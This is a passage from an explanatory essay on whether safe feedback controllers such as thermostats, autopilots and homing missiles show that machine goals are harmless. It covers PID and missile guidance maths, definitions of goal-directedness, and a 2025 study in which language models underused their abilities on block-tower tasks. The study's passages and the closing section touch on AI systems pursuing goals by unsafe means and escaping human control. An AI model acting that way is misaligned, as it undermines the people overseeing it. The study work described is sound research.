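# Do safe thermostats, autopilots and guided missiles show that machine goals are not the danger?

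## How a feedback controller pursues a setpoint

A feedback controller measures a quantity, compares it with a target value and acts to shrink the difference. Thermostats, aircraft autopilots, homing missiles and the regulators on factory tanks and boilers all work this way, and all of them steer towards something. This complicates the argument that past technology was safe because it lacked goals, and that its record is therefore poor evidence about artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which will have goals. If past machines had goals too, and were safe, then goals may not be the danger.

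### The loop

A sensor measures the controlled quantity. The controller subtracts the reading from the *setpoint*, or target value, to get the *error*. It uses the error to compute a command for an *actuator*, the part that acts on the world, such as a heater, a valve or a rudder. The actuator changes the process (the room, the tank, the aircraft), the sensor registers the change, and the cycle repeats. The US Department of Energy's *Process Controls*, a handbook on the instruments of nuclear facilities, divides the cycle into four functions: measurement, comparison, computation and correction.

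The subtraction determines the direction of the correction. When the room is too cold, the error is positive and the controller increases the heat. When the room is too hot, the error is negative and the controller reduces it. Engineers call this negative feedback because the action opposes the deviation. Positive feedback adds to the deviation, as when a microphone is too close to its loudspeaker and the sound builds to a howl.

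A machine without a feedback loop does not adjust when conditions change. In the handbook's example, a pump feeds chemicals into a water system at a speed set by an operator. If the water's chemistry changes, the pump keeps running at that speed until the operator adjusts it. A feedback loop corrects for such changes without information about their cause. A thermostat responds in the same way to an open window and to nightfall because it detects both only as a fall in temperature. Crude parts can therefore control a quantity accurately, but only the quantity that the sensor measures.

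A controller's *authority* is how much its actuators can change in the world. It is distinct from the setpoint and from how cleverly the controller computes its commands.

*The Engineering of Purpose*, a history of feedback controllers, begins with a water clock that Ktesibios built in Alexandria in the third century BC, with a mechanism much like the float valve in a toilet tank. Cornelis Drebbel's furnace, described in a surviving document from 1624, kept its fire at a chosen temperature. James Watt's governor of 1788 regulated the speed of steam engines, and in 1927 Harold Black applied negative feedback to telephone amplifiers.

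### A thermostat in numbers

The simplest thermostat switches the heating fully on below the setpoint and fully off above it. The size of the error makes no difference, and the temperature cycles around the setpoint. A proportional controller instead sets the actuator's output to the error multiplied by a fixed number, called the gain, so smaller errors produce smaller corrections.

Take a room that loses 100 watts for every degree by which it is warmer than the air outside, on a day when the outside air is at 0 °C. The setpoint is 20 °C, and the heater delivers 900 watts per degree of error. At 17 °C the error is three degrees, so the heater gives 2,700 watts against a loss of 1,700, and the room warms. As it warms, the error shrinks, the heating falls off and the losses climb. The two balance at the temperature T for which

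100 × T = 900 × (20 − T)

which gives T = 18 °C. Heater and losses both stand at 1,800 watts, and the room stays two degrees short of its target for as long as the weather holds.

This gap remains even when the controller is working properly. A proportional controller produces heat only in response to an error, so some error has to remain for any heat to flow. Process engineers call the gap "offset" or "droop". According to Åström and Murray's *Feedback Systems* (2020), each unit of change in the setpoint leaves an error of 1/(1 + k<sub>p</sub>P(0)), where k<sub>p</sub> is the gain and P(0) is the lasting change in the controlled quantity per unit of actuator output. Each extra watt eventually warms this room by a hundredth of a degree, so k<sub>p</sub>P(0) is 9, and the gap is a tenth of 20 degrees. A gain of 1,900 watts per degree would halve the gap, but no finite gain would eliminate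 it.

A second term, the integral term, corrects this by adding up the error over time. At 18 °C the total keeps growing, and the heater's output grows with it until the room reaches 20 °C. There the error is zero, so the proportional term contributes nothing and the integral term supplies all of the 2,000 watts that the room now loses. Whatever the details of the room, if the system settles at all, it must settle at zero error, because any other error would keep changing the total, and with it the heat. If the outside air then dropped to −10 °C, the room would sink to 17 °C under proportional control alone. With the integral term it would return to 20 °C, at 3,000 watts, without the controller measuring the outside temperature.

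Adding a third term gives the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller:

u(t) = k<sub>p</sub> e(t) + k<sub>i</sub> ∫ e(τ) dτ + k<sub>d</sub> de(t)/dt

Here u is the command to the actuator, e is the error, and the three constants k set the weight of each term. The proportional term depends on the current error, the integral term on the error accumulated so far, and the derivative term on how fast the error is changing. The derivative term amounts to a short forecast, since it extends the present trend in a straight line. A PID controller has no other foresight and no model of the room.

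Most industrial controllers use this formula. Åström and Murray cite a 2002 survey of more than eleven thousand controllers in refineries, chemical works and paper mills, in which 97% of the regulatory controllers used PID feedback. Many PID controllers omit the derivative term, which forecasts the error, because it amplifies sensor noise. In a survey of more than 100 boiler-turbine units in Guangdong, 94.4% of controllers had only the proportional and integral terms.

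Better tuning does not increase the heater's maximum output. If the outside air falls to −15 °C, holding the room at 20 °C would take 3,500 watts. A heater that can give at most 3,000 watts runs at full power, and the room settles at 15 °C. The integral total keeps growing. When the weather turns mild, it keeps the heater on well past the setpoint, until errors of the opposite sign have reduced it. Engineers call this windup, and a well-built controller includes a rule to prevent it.

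### Tanks, aircraft and missiles

In a plant, the same loop may hold the level of water in a tank. A transmitter measures the level, the controller compares it with the level an operator has set, and a supply valve opens or closes to correct the difference. One design in the Department of Energy handbook needs no electronics. A lever connects a float on the water to the valve, and a four-inch change in level moves the valve through its full four-inch stroke. Shifting the lever's pivot changes the gain. A pressure controller differs only in what it senses and which valve it moves.

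Large plants arrange these loops in layers. A high-level controller calculates what the temperatures and flows should be and sends these values as setpoints to PID controllers, which connect directly to the sensors and actuators. The PID controllers cannot judge the setpoints they receive. Operators remain responsible for the whole process. According to the handbook, they should check the automatic controls periodically and run the process by hand if the controls fail.

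An autopilot on altitude hold has a similar layered structure. *Automated Flight Control*, a training chapter from the US Federal Aviation Administration, uses the word "goal" for the heading, altitude or speed that a pilot selects. When the pilot presses the altitude button, the air pressure at that moment becomes the setpoint. If the pressure rises, the aircraft has sunk, so the autopilot commands a nose-up change in pitch and an electric servo moves the elevator, the hinged surface on the tail that raises or lowers the nose. In Garmin's *Altitude Hold Mode (ALT)* (2026), a page from a current autopilot manual, the reference altitude is the present altitude to the nearest 10 feet.

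Designers deliberately limit what this loop can command. According to Garmin's *Pitch Axis and Trim* (2026), the system caps the pitch angle and the rate of change it can command before any signal reaches the servo. The autopilot has no built-in time limit. Left alone, it holds its altitude or heading until the fuel runs out, and in heading mode it does not follow the route the pilot has programmed into the navigation computer. A setpoint can also exceed what the aircraft can do. The FAA warns that if a pilot selects a rate of climb the engine cannot sustain, the autopilot will fly the aircraft into a stall.

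Homing missiles carry a feedback loop on board. An unguided rocket cannot change course after launch, so a gust of wind that pushes it aside causes a miss. Palumbo (2010), in *Guest Editor's Introduction*, describes how a homing missile corrects its course. A seeker in the nose tracks the target by its heat or by radar. A filter uses the noisy signal to estimate the target's position and motion. A guidance law converts the estimate into a commanded acceleration, and an autopilot moves fins or thrusters to produce it. The missile's motion changes what the seeker detects, which closes the loop.

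The missile's setpoint is a rotation rate of zero for the line of sight, the straight line from missile to target. If that line stops rotating while the range shrinks, the missile is on a collision course, so any rotation is error. Sailors use the same rule as a warning, because a ship that stays on the same bearing while it draws nearer will collide with theirs. Steering at the target's present position would leave the missile trailing behind a fast aircraft.

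Proportional navigation, one of the oldest and most common guidance laws, corrects that error in proportion:

commanded acceleration = N × closing speed × rotation rate of the line of sight

The command acts at right angles to the line of sight, and N is a constant the designer picks. With N = 4, a closing speed of 1,000 metres per second and a line of sight that turns at 0.01 radians (a little over half a degree) per second, the command is 40 m/s², about four times the acceleration of gravity.

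N has to be greater than 2, and the reason lies in the geometry. As the range closes, any sideways drift sweeps out a larger angle each second, so the line of sight tends to turn faster of its own accord. Palumbo, Blauwkamp and Lloyd (2010), in *Basic Principles of Homing Guidance*, set out the equations of motion. For a target on a straight course and a missile that responds instantly, they reduce to

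range × change in rotation rate per second = (2 − N) × closing speed × rotation rate

If N is below 2, the right-hand side has the same sign as the rotation, so the rotation grows, whereas it dies away if N is above 2. With N = 4 and a constant closing speed, the rotation rate is proportional to the square of the range. When the missile in the example has halved its distance, the line of sight is turning at 0.0025 radians per second and the commanded acceleration has fallen to 10 m/s².

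A real missile has less freedom than the equation allows. It typically cannot control its acceleration along its own length, so it can steer but cannot speed up at will. At low altitude, the strength of its structure limits how hard it can turn. By the mid-1970s, engineers also expected aircraft and missiles that could dodge too sharply for plain proportional navigation, and they began to derive guidance laws by minimising an objective function, often with an estimate of the target's own acceleration. Palumbo, Blauwkamp and Lloyd (2010), in *Modern Homing Missile Guidance Theory and Techniques*, observe that most if not all of these newer laws contain proportional navigation as a special case.

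### Why delay and high gain cause oscillation

A larger gain shrinks the error, but delay limits how high the gain can be set. A controller acts on a measurement, and by the time the action takes effect, the measurement is out of date. The Department of Energy handbook attributes the lag to three properties of the process, which it illustrates with a cooler for lubricating oil. The metal, water and oil store heat, so the temperature changes slowly. The tube walls resist the flow of heat. The oil also takes time to travel from the cooler to the sensor, and until it arrives the sensor does not register the change.

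A feedback controller can adjust in the right direction every time and still increase the error if its corrections are too large. In a simple example, a controller corrects a room's temperature once a minute by a fixed multiple of the error, and each correction takes full effect before the next reading. The room starts one degree too cold. With a multiple of 0.5, the error shrinks to 0.5 degrees, then 0.25. With 1.5, the controller overshoots, and the room is half a degree too warm, then a quarter of a degree too cold, but the swings still fade. With 2.5, the swings grow, and the room is 1.5 degrees too warm, then 2.25 too cold, then nearly 3.4 too warm.

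A one-minute delay in the readings halves the largest multiple at which the loop stays stable. With fresh readings, a multiple of 1 removes the error in a single step. If the controller works from the reading before last, the same multiple makes the temperature swing endlessly between one degree too cold and one degree too warm, and any higher multiple makes the swings grow.

Åström and Murray analyze a smoother case, proportional control of a process with three equal lags in series. As the gain rises from 1 to 2 to 5, the lasting error falls from 50% to 33% to 17% of the change in setpoint, but the response oscillates more. At a gain of 8 the loop becomes unstable. Derivative action can help because it reduces the correction while the error is still shrinking.

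*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) defined purposeful behaviour as behaviour directed towards a final condition. It described the same failure in a machine that steers towards a moving light. If the machine overshoots, the light is then further off to the other side, so the machine turns back harder, and it swings wider each time until it misses. The paper compared this to a patient with damage to the cerebellum whose hand shakes more as he lifts a glass of water closer to his mouth.

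The dome over a missile's seeker bends the incoming signal by an amount that depends on the viewing angle. When the missile turns, that angle changes and the target appears to move, so the guidance computer receives a signal that combines the target's motion with some of the missile's own. Palumbo and colleagues show that this second, unwanted feedback loop can make guidance unstable, particularly at high altitude, where the missile is slow to turn.

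Oscillations cannot grow forever, because the controller can only act so strongly. A valve, for example, cannot move past fully open or fully shut. According to the Department of Energy, an oscillation that keeps increasing drives the valve to those limits, and the process goes out of control.

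## What it means for a machine to have a goal

A thermostat steers a room towards 20 °C, but whether that temperature is its goal depends on the definition of a goal. Some definitions require only behaviour that any feedback controller shows. Others require the machine to adjust when its actions start to have different effects, which an ordinary thermostat does not do. The safety of thermostats is evidence about the goals of AI systems only if both have goals in the same sense.

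### The classification of 1943

The idea that thermostats and missiles have goals goes back to the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow. According to *The Engineering of Purpose*, Wiener and Bigelow had developed feedback systems for aiming anti-aircraft guns during the Second World War. They realised that a machine had to be goal-directed to behave like a human gunner.

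Rosenblueth and colleagues classified an object's behaviour by its input and output, without examining its internal workings. Input meant any outside event that changes the object, and output meant any change the object produces in its surroundings.

Behaviour is *active* if the object supplies the energy for it. A thrown object is passive, because the energy came from the throw. A soaring bird is passive too, since it only controls energy that stays outside it.

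The 1943 paper "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls active behaviour *purposeful* if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, and random otherwise. The goal is a final condition in which the object "reaches a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. The paper concedes that "may be interpreted" is vague, but keeps the concept because people plainly have purposes. For example, someone who lifts a glass of water chooses to bring it to their mouth, but doesn't choose which muscles contract or by how much.

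Not every machine passes this test. Engineers design a roulette wheel to have no purpose. A clock has a purpose for its maker and runs in an orderly way, but its movement does not tend towards a final condition. A gun may serve its user's purpose, but the user can also fire it at random, so reaching a target is not part of how the gun works. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism passes the test because it steers itself to its target. Rosenblueth and colleagues called such machines *intrinsically* purposeful, to separate the machine's purpose from that of its maker or user.

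Purposeful behaviour may or may not involve feedback. A snake strikes at a frog too fast for any signal from the frog to correct the strike. An engineer can likewise aim a machine at a lamp even if the machine can't detect light. A target-seeking torpedo receives signals from its target and corrects its course throughout. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" revived an old philosophical word, *teleology*, the study of ends, to describe purpose controlled by feedback. Teleology had fallen into disrepute because it seemed to require a future event to cause a present one. Feedback removes this difficulty because the present error drives the correction.

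The last division concerns prediction. An amoeba only follows the source it reacts to. A bloodhound on a trail doesn't predict either, because a smell gives it only spatial information. A cat chasing a mouse uses first-order prediction, since it runs towards where the mouse is going to be. Hitting a moving target with a stone takes second-order prediction, because the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the target and the stone. Shooting with a sling or a bow requires a higher order still. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" suggests that humans may differ from other mammals partly in how many orders of prediction they can manage.

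The thermostat does not appear in the 1943 paper and became the standard example later. Together with its heater, it is active, purposeful, governed by feedback and non-predictive. On its own it is passive, like the bird, because it only switches energy that stays outside it. The classification ignores the insides of a machine, as a missile under proportional navigation shows. The missile's outward behaviour counts as predictive because it flies towards the place where the target will be, as the cat does, even though its guidance formula uses only the present rotation of the line of sight and does not forecast the target's position.

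### Pendulums, decoys and missing goals

Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, objected to almost all of this in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950). He pointed out that the definition of behaviour was too wide, since an object that sits perfectly still "behaves" if the things around it move and so change its relation to its surroundings. He also complained that "correlation" was left undefined. In ordinary use, two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relation, and on that reading almost any outcome could serve as the final condition. Tugby, in *Teleology*, a short book on goals and functions in nature, recounts another of Taylor's examples, in which a pendulum disturbed by a gust of wind swings back to its lowest point, much as if that point were its goal.

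Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, published in the same October 1950 issue of *Philosophy of Science*. They applied the concept of purpose even to very simple objects. As Tugby notes, they cited a magnetic compass and a weighted roulette wheel as goal-directed. They had used an unweighted wheel as an example of purposelessness, but the weight makes the wheel tend towards one position. They also treated purpose as a matter of degree and proposed a test for it, in which an experimenter puts the system in varied situations and observes whether its behaviour changes so that it still reaches the suspected goal.

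*The Engineering of Purpose* quotes another of their examples, a car that follows a man along a road to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour if the driver were a mechanism with suitable sensors instead of a human. The car could follow the same path in either case.

The definition is too broad. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* discusses a marble in a bowl, which rolls back to the bottom when pushed in any direction and so passes the experimenter's test. Nearly everything that settles into an equilibrium would pass too. The philosopher Ernest Nagel, who defended an account of this kind, admitted that a concept that applies to nearly every process no longer distinguishes anything. He therefore added the condition that the variables governing the system must be independent of one another, apart from the links the system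 itself creates. A steam engine and its speed governor meet this condition because, when the governor is disconnected, any engine speed is compatible with any position of the governor's arms.

Bedau answered that a pendulum can be made more and more complicated without gaining a goal. If the bob hangs from a rubber band whose length varies with temperature, two independent variables govern its swing, and a magnet underneath adds a second independent force that pulls it back to the bottom. Bedau concluded that complexity does not make a system goal-directed, and that a system is goal-directed only if its behaviour is good for someone or something. A steam engine with a governor qualifies because it benefits its users, and by the same reasoning so does a thermostat.

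A simpler repair, which Tugby also describes, is to require negative feedback. This excludes the marble, which has no sensor or actuator and compares nothing with a target. It excludes all Bedau's pendulums, including the most elaborate, for the same reason. The thermostat still counts as having a goal, and the requirement makes no appeal to value. It also fits the cybernetic sense of "goal", in which signals about the remaining error steer the device.

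In 1959 and 1963 the philosopher Israel Scheffler raised two difficulties with explaining goals by feedback, the first of which Taylor had already raised. First, people and animals pursue things that do not exist. A chemist may spend years searching for an element that does not exist, and no signals can come from it to guide the search, as the feedback account requires. Second, the same behaviour can fit several goals equally well, especially if it fails. In Tugby's example, a baby cries at night while the parents sleep through it. The baby may have wanted milk, play or a cuddle, and the crying alone does not determine which.

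The problem of the missing goal does not arise for a thermostat. Its setpoint is a physical feature of the device, such as the position of a dial, and the thermostat compares its readings with that setpoint even if the room never reaches 20 °C. This internal standard steers the device, so it needs no signal from a warm room that does not yet exist. A missile that loses its target has no such internal standard for the target's location.

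Both devices behave in ways that fit more than one goal. Until a heat-seeking missile turns away from an aircraft to follow a flare, its flight fits "hit the aircraft" and "hit the strongest source of heat" equally well. A thermostat's ordinary behaviour likewise fits both "keep the room at 20 °C" and "keep the sensor at 20 °C". A candle under the sensor reveals the difference, because the heating stays off while the room grows cold. The designers had the aircraft and the room in mind, but using their intentions to pick out the goal would make it a fact about them, whereas Rosenblueth and colleagues wanted the purpose to belong to the machine.

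### Goals as a means of prediction

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in ascribing a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. We can predict it from the system's material make-up and the laws of physics, which he called the *physical stance*. We can also take the *intentional stance*, which means treating the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires and asking what such an agent would do.

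A falling stone has no goal in this sense, because saying that it wants to reach the ground would not explain its curved path, which Newton's laws predict directly. AlphaGo, the program that Google DeepMind built to play the board game Go, is a much stronger case. Even the part of it that proposes moves without searching ahead plays at a high level. A mechanical description of that part is a vast list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a good deal of its play.

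*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses both cases, as well as the thermostat, which Dennett regarded as the simplest artefact to which the intentional stance applies. The paper places the thermostat "on the knife edge". The thermostat can be described by a rule (if the temperature is below the setpoint, start heating) or by a goal (keep the temperature close to the setpoint), and neither description is much simpler than the other.

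They then turned the comparison into a calculation. A *device* description states which output follows which input. An *agent* description states what the system optimises and derives the outputs from that. If the observer begins with no preference between the two kinds, Bayes' rule gives

probability of an agent = G / (G + D)

where G is the probability that the agent descriptions, taken together, assign to the observed behaviour, and D is the probability that the device descriptions assign to it. In one version of the theory, each description starts with a weight that halves for every extra bit of length. Suppose that the best rule and the best goal predict a system perfectly, but the goal takes ten bits fewer to write down. The odds in favour of an agent are then about 2<sup>10</sup>, or roughly a thousand to one. For a thermostat the two lengths are nearly equal, and the probability stays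 near one half however long one watches.

To test this, Orseau and colleagues moved a triangle around a grid with walls and balloons of four colours. Under the device hypothesis, a table determined the triangle's next move from its previous move and the kind of square ahead. There were about 10<sup>14</sup> possible tables. Under the agent hypothesis, the triangle was heading for one of the balloons. Some paths, such as one that follows the walls, fit the device hypothesis better, while others fit the agent hypothesis. The method can also recognise an agent that changes its goal, as long as it does so rarely.

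The resulting probability depends on the observer and the descriptions that observer has to choose from. The method also considers only what the system actually does. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) objects that this could classify a rock as an agent if it happened to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, because it would be perfectly suited to stopping the water. The paper adds that comparing description lengths fails in very simple cases. If a system makes a single choice between two options, the description of its behaviour is already so short that mentioning a goal could not shorten it.

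### Whether the system would adapt

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A policy is the rule that determines what the system does given what it observes. A rock in a pipe would stay as it was if the pipe were widened, but a firm would probably change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

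Their worked example is a mouse on the middle square of three. It can set off to the left or the right, but the floor is icy, and it ends up where it meant to go only three times in four. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten. If the mouse sets off to the right, its chance of cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and if it sets off to the left the chance is 0.3. Now let the experimenter move the cheese, so that it is on the left nine times in ten, and give the mouse enough trials to find out. The two chances change places. A mouse that is after the cheese will start to go left, while one that only has a habit of turning right will not. The same experiment can be run on the ice. If the mouse slipped three times in four, going left would be the better way to reach cheese on the right.

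The thermostat fails this test. If someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still turn it on when the room was too cold, and would leave it on as the room got colder. A thermostat can compensate for a weaker heater by running it longer, but it is still following the same rule. Kenton and colleagues therefore conclude that a thermostat by itself is not an agent.

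Kenton and colleagues reach a different verdict when they consider the thermostat together with the process that created it. They count the combined system of designers and thermostat as an agent because it adapts. Had the designers known that the device in the wall would cool the room, they would have wired the thermostat the other way round. Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns by trial and error from rewards, the same way. The training process adapts to a changed environment, but the finished policy, once frozen, generally does not. They consider it an important insight that simple agents often owe much of their goal-directedness to the process that made them.

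The verdict is plausible for thermostats, but it removes the distinction between a clock and a torpedo that the 1943 classification by Rosenblueth and colleagues was meant to secure. Clockmakers would also cut different gears if gears worked differently, so a clock taken together with its makers passes as well.

Some AI systems may pass this test without their makers retraining them. Kenton and colleagues observe that humans are easy to classify because one can tell them that their actions now have different consequences. A language model that operates software can be told this too. If it then changes its plan, it has changed the rule by which it acts in that environment, even though its weights stay the same.

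### A score for goal-directedness

Classifying systems as goal-directed or not cannot show that one is more goal-directed than another. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a number that can, called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*. Following Dennett, it is based on how well a goal predicts a system's behaviour, measured as the improvement over random guessing.

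The calculation begins with a choice of which actions to treat as decisions and which goal to test, in the form of a utility function that gives each outcome a value. Entropy is a measure of randomness. For every level of success that is possible, one constructs the most random policy that reaches that level, so that the model assumes nothing about the system beyond the goal and how well it pursues it. One then picks the policy that predicts the observed behaviour best. The score is the average of

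ln(probability that this policy gave to the action taken) − ln(1 / number of options)

added up over all the decisions.

Take a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model is one that also expects it to go towards the cheese with probability 0.8. Its average log-probability is

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

A coin toss would score ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference between the two scores, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has a goal-directedness of 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

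A thermostat that always switches the heater the way that brings the room closer to the setpoint scores 0.69 per decision on this scale, the same as the perfect mouse, and 69 over a hundred readings. If the heater is unplugged, the score drops to zero, because a system cannot be goal-directed towards something it cannot affect. A thermostat with crossed wires, which always makes the error larger, also scores 0.69 per decision. MacDermott and colleagues score a policy that reliably does the worst thing as highly as one that reliably does the best, because neither is likely to happen by accident, though they mention that the worst policy's score could be given a minus sign.

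In an experiment on a grid of four rows and ten columns, the score with respect to a goal fell as the region that counted as the goal was enlarged in steps. More policies succeed at an easy goal, so success is weaker evidence that the system was aiming at it. A high score therefore means the outcome would be hard to produce by chance. It does not measure how much of the world the goal covers or how much harm pursuing it could do.

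They also proved a result that bears on Scheffler's problem of several goals. If a decision can influence a distant outcome only through an intermediate one, the system is at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate outcome as towards the distant one. A thermostat affects the residents' comfort only through the room's temperature, so it must be at least as goal-directed towards the temperature as towards their comfort. Its behaviour alone therefore gives no reason to describe its goal as comfort rather than temperature.

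A system's goal-directedness score depends heavily on which outcomes the investigator measures. If the system aims at something the investigator didn't think to include, its score will be too low. When any utility function is allowed, every system without randomness gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would tell us little. The method also requires running different policies in the system's environment, and the computation may be infeasible for complex systems.

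### Measurements on language models

A strong chess player who plays carelessly may still beat a weak one who is giving everything. Success reflects ability as well as effort, and Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, set out to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and they compute it as

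(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of capabilities − random result)

Suppose a model would build a 15 cm tower by choosing at random and an 18 cm tower by using its full abilities. If it builds a 17 cm tower, its goal-directedness is 2/3, because it gained 2 of the possible 3 cm. Even a weak model can score 1 if it uses its full abilities.

The tasks took place in a simulated world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. A model could measure a block any number of times, with a random error of about 10% each time. One task was to build the highest possible tower from two blocks. Another was to divide blocks of known height into two towers as nearly equal as possible, which tests how many arrangements the model will work through. In a third, the model also had to build the towers, while one action in five went wrong at random and irrelevant Wikipedia passages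 sometimes interrupted it. The last task combined all of these. To estimate each model's capability, Everitt and colleagues tested the component skills separately, then simulated 10,000 runs in which the model used those skills to the full.

In March and April 2025, researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Most fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but even they appeared to fall somewhat short when they had to gather information. Every model measured a block fewer times when finding its height was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking more.

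The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and in nearly the same order by how readily they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. This suggests a fairly stable trait that differs from skill. GPT-4o, for instance, was nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement when that was the whole task, but did no better than the others when building was part of a larger job. Results improved when the models were told to "really go for it" and got worse when they were told the answer did not matter, but encouragement did not close the gap.

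Much stronger models have since replaced all eight, so the scores are of historical interest, but the method is still usable. It assumes that a model shows its full ability on a small task, and it measures only how well the model pursues the goal in the prompt. A model that seems slack may be pursuing a different goal that its developers trained into it, such as keeping its answers short.

By this definition a working thermostat would score 1, because it uses all the ability it has. That would make it more goal-directed than any of the language models were on the tower tasks, although they can all do far more. The score therefore cannot by itself indicate how dangerous a system is. Everitt and colleagues treat excessive goal-directedness as a prerequisite for one kind of danger, in which an AI system uses unsafe means to pursue a longer-term goal.

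### Whether the goal lies in the observer

If a system's goal is whatever best predicts its behaviour, the goal seems to depend on who is predicting. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) accept this in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They argue that a measurement shows how well a system fits the model the investigator chose for it.

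Much of their case concerns how finely to specify a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece or any piece, all of it or only the protein, a meal now or food to store for later. Each of these goals predicts the same run across the grid. A test can separate any two of them, but there is always a further distinction to draw. The problem is harder still if two mice compete for the cheese, because each mouse's behavior depends on what it expects the other to do, which depends in turn on what the other expects of it, and the calculations soon become too large to carry out.

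Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that the definition of MacDermott and colleagues is too permissive, using the example of a mouse in a grid with no cheese. All strategies are then equally good, so even random wandering is optimal. This objection is weak because the score in this case is zero, as Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge, and zero is a reasonable score for a mouse whose behaviour provides no evidence of a goal.

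Looking inside a machine may not reveal its goal without relying on an observer's interpretation. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They infer that systems can realise the same goal in so many ways that they share no common trace of it. The evidence for this general claim is thin, because the networks and tasks were artificial and, as they acknowledge, the classifier may have failed because of its type.

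Bedau objected to an older version of the idea, on which a system has a goal only if people take an interest in the state it maintains. He argued that undiscovered organisms have goals although nobody has an interest in them, and that caring about where a marble comes to rest does not give the marble a goal. These objections do not fully apply to Rajcic and Søgaard's version, because in theirs the observer contributes a model rather than an interest.

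The observer's interpretation matters least for feedback controllers. An engineer can open a thermostat, trace its wires and establish that it compares the measured temperature with the setpoint on the dial. Whether to call the setpoint a goal is a question of terminology, but engineers will agree on what the setpoint is. A large neural network may have no comparable part to inspect, so investigators have to infer its goal from behaviour alone, which fits more possible goals than a known mechanism does.

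A thermostat's target temperature also comes from outside, when someone turns the dial. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, observes that feedback explains how a system regulates its behaviour once it has a target, but not how it chooses among possible targets or whether it should act at all. A general AI agent, which can pursue many kinds of task by choosing and carrying out its own steps, has to set intermediate targets even if a person supplies the task. Some definitions include such abilities. Kenton and colleagues cite one from 2020 by the researcher Richard Ngo that lists self-awareness, planning, choosing actions by their consequences, large scale, coherence and flexibility, of which a thermostat has at most coherence.

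The table applies four of the definitions to five devices. The entries for the clock and the target-seeking torpedo under the 1943 definition, and for the thermostat under the 2018 and 2022 definitions, come directly from the papers. The other entries are inferred from the definitions.

| Device | Purposeful, according to Rosenblueth and colleagues? | Does a goal predict it better than a rule, as Orseau and colleagues ask? | Would it adapt if its actions had other effects, as Kenton and colleagues require? | Score on the measure of MacDermott and colleagues |
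|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | No: it has no final condition | No: a short rule predicts it | No | Zero with respect to the time of day, which it cannot affect |
| Thermostat | Yes, with feedback and without prediction | Undecided: rule and goal are about equally simple | Not alone; yes together with its designers | Up to 0.69 for each on–off decision |
| Homing missile | Yes, with feedback; predictive if it leads its target | Close to undecided: the guidance law is also short | Not alone, if its guidance law is fixed; yes together with its designers | High with respect to its distance from the target |
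| Chess program | Yes, with feedback from the board and high-order prediction | Yes: "it wants to win" is far shorter than the code | Yes, if it searches ahead and receives the changed rules; a frozen network needs retraining | At most 3.4 for each move with 30 legal options |
| General AI agent | Yes, once it has a task | Yes, as far as the task predicts what it does | Often, if it can read or discover what has changed | Depends on which outcomes the investigator measures |

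## The argument from safe controllers, premise by premise

Thermostats and homing missiles have goals under the definition that Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow gave in 1943. Several published warnings about AI contrast machines that decide for themselves with earlier inventions that did not. Thermostats and missiles look like counterexamples to that contrast, but how much they weaken it depends on the exact claims in the warnings.

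### Statements that AI differs from earlier technology

The historian Yuval Noah Harari has drawn this contrast many times. In September 2023, as Fortune (2023) reported, he told a London audience that AI was "the first tool in history that can make decisions by itself". Atom bombs could not decide anything, he said, and a human decided to bomb Hiroshima. By January 2026 he had stopped calling AI a tool. In a Davos session transcribed in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he described it as an agent that can learn, change and make decisions by itself. A person decides whether to use a knife for salad or for murder, he said, but AI is a knife that can decide by itself. His essay *Artificial Intelligence*, written for a bookseller's website, makes the same contrast with Gutenberg's printing press, which could copy the Bible but could not write a new commentary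 on it.

In these passages, Harari writes about decisions and learning rather than goals. *AI may pursue goals*, a page from an introduction to AI safety, says that people can use AI tools for good or ill "like all technologies", whereas AI agents could have goals of their own and adapt their actions to reach them.

In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, Vold and Harris (2021) argue more carefully that an AI arms race and AI weapons have much in common with the dangers of earlier technologies such as nuclear weapons. But they consider the control problem, in which people cannot control a system whose goals conflict with human values, "novel to AI as technology".

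Harari draws comparisons only with a knife, a bomb and a printing press, none of which has a feedback loop. A heat-seeking missile would have made the contrast harder to draw, because after launch it turns towards one source of heat and away from another without a human making that decision.

### From safe controllers to breadth and generality

The reply to these statements runs as follows:

1. Feedback controllers have goals.
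2. Feedback controllers have been safe.
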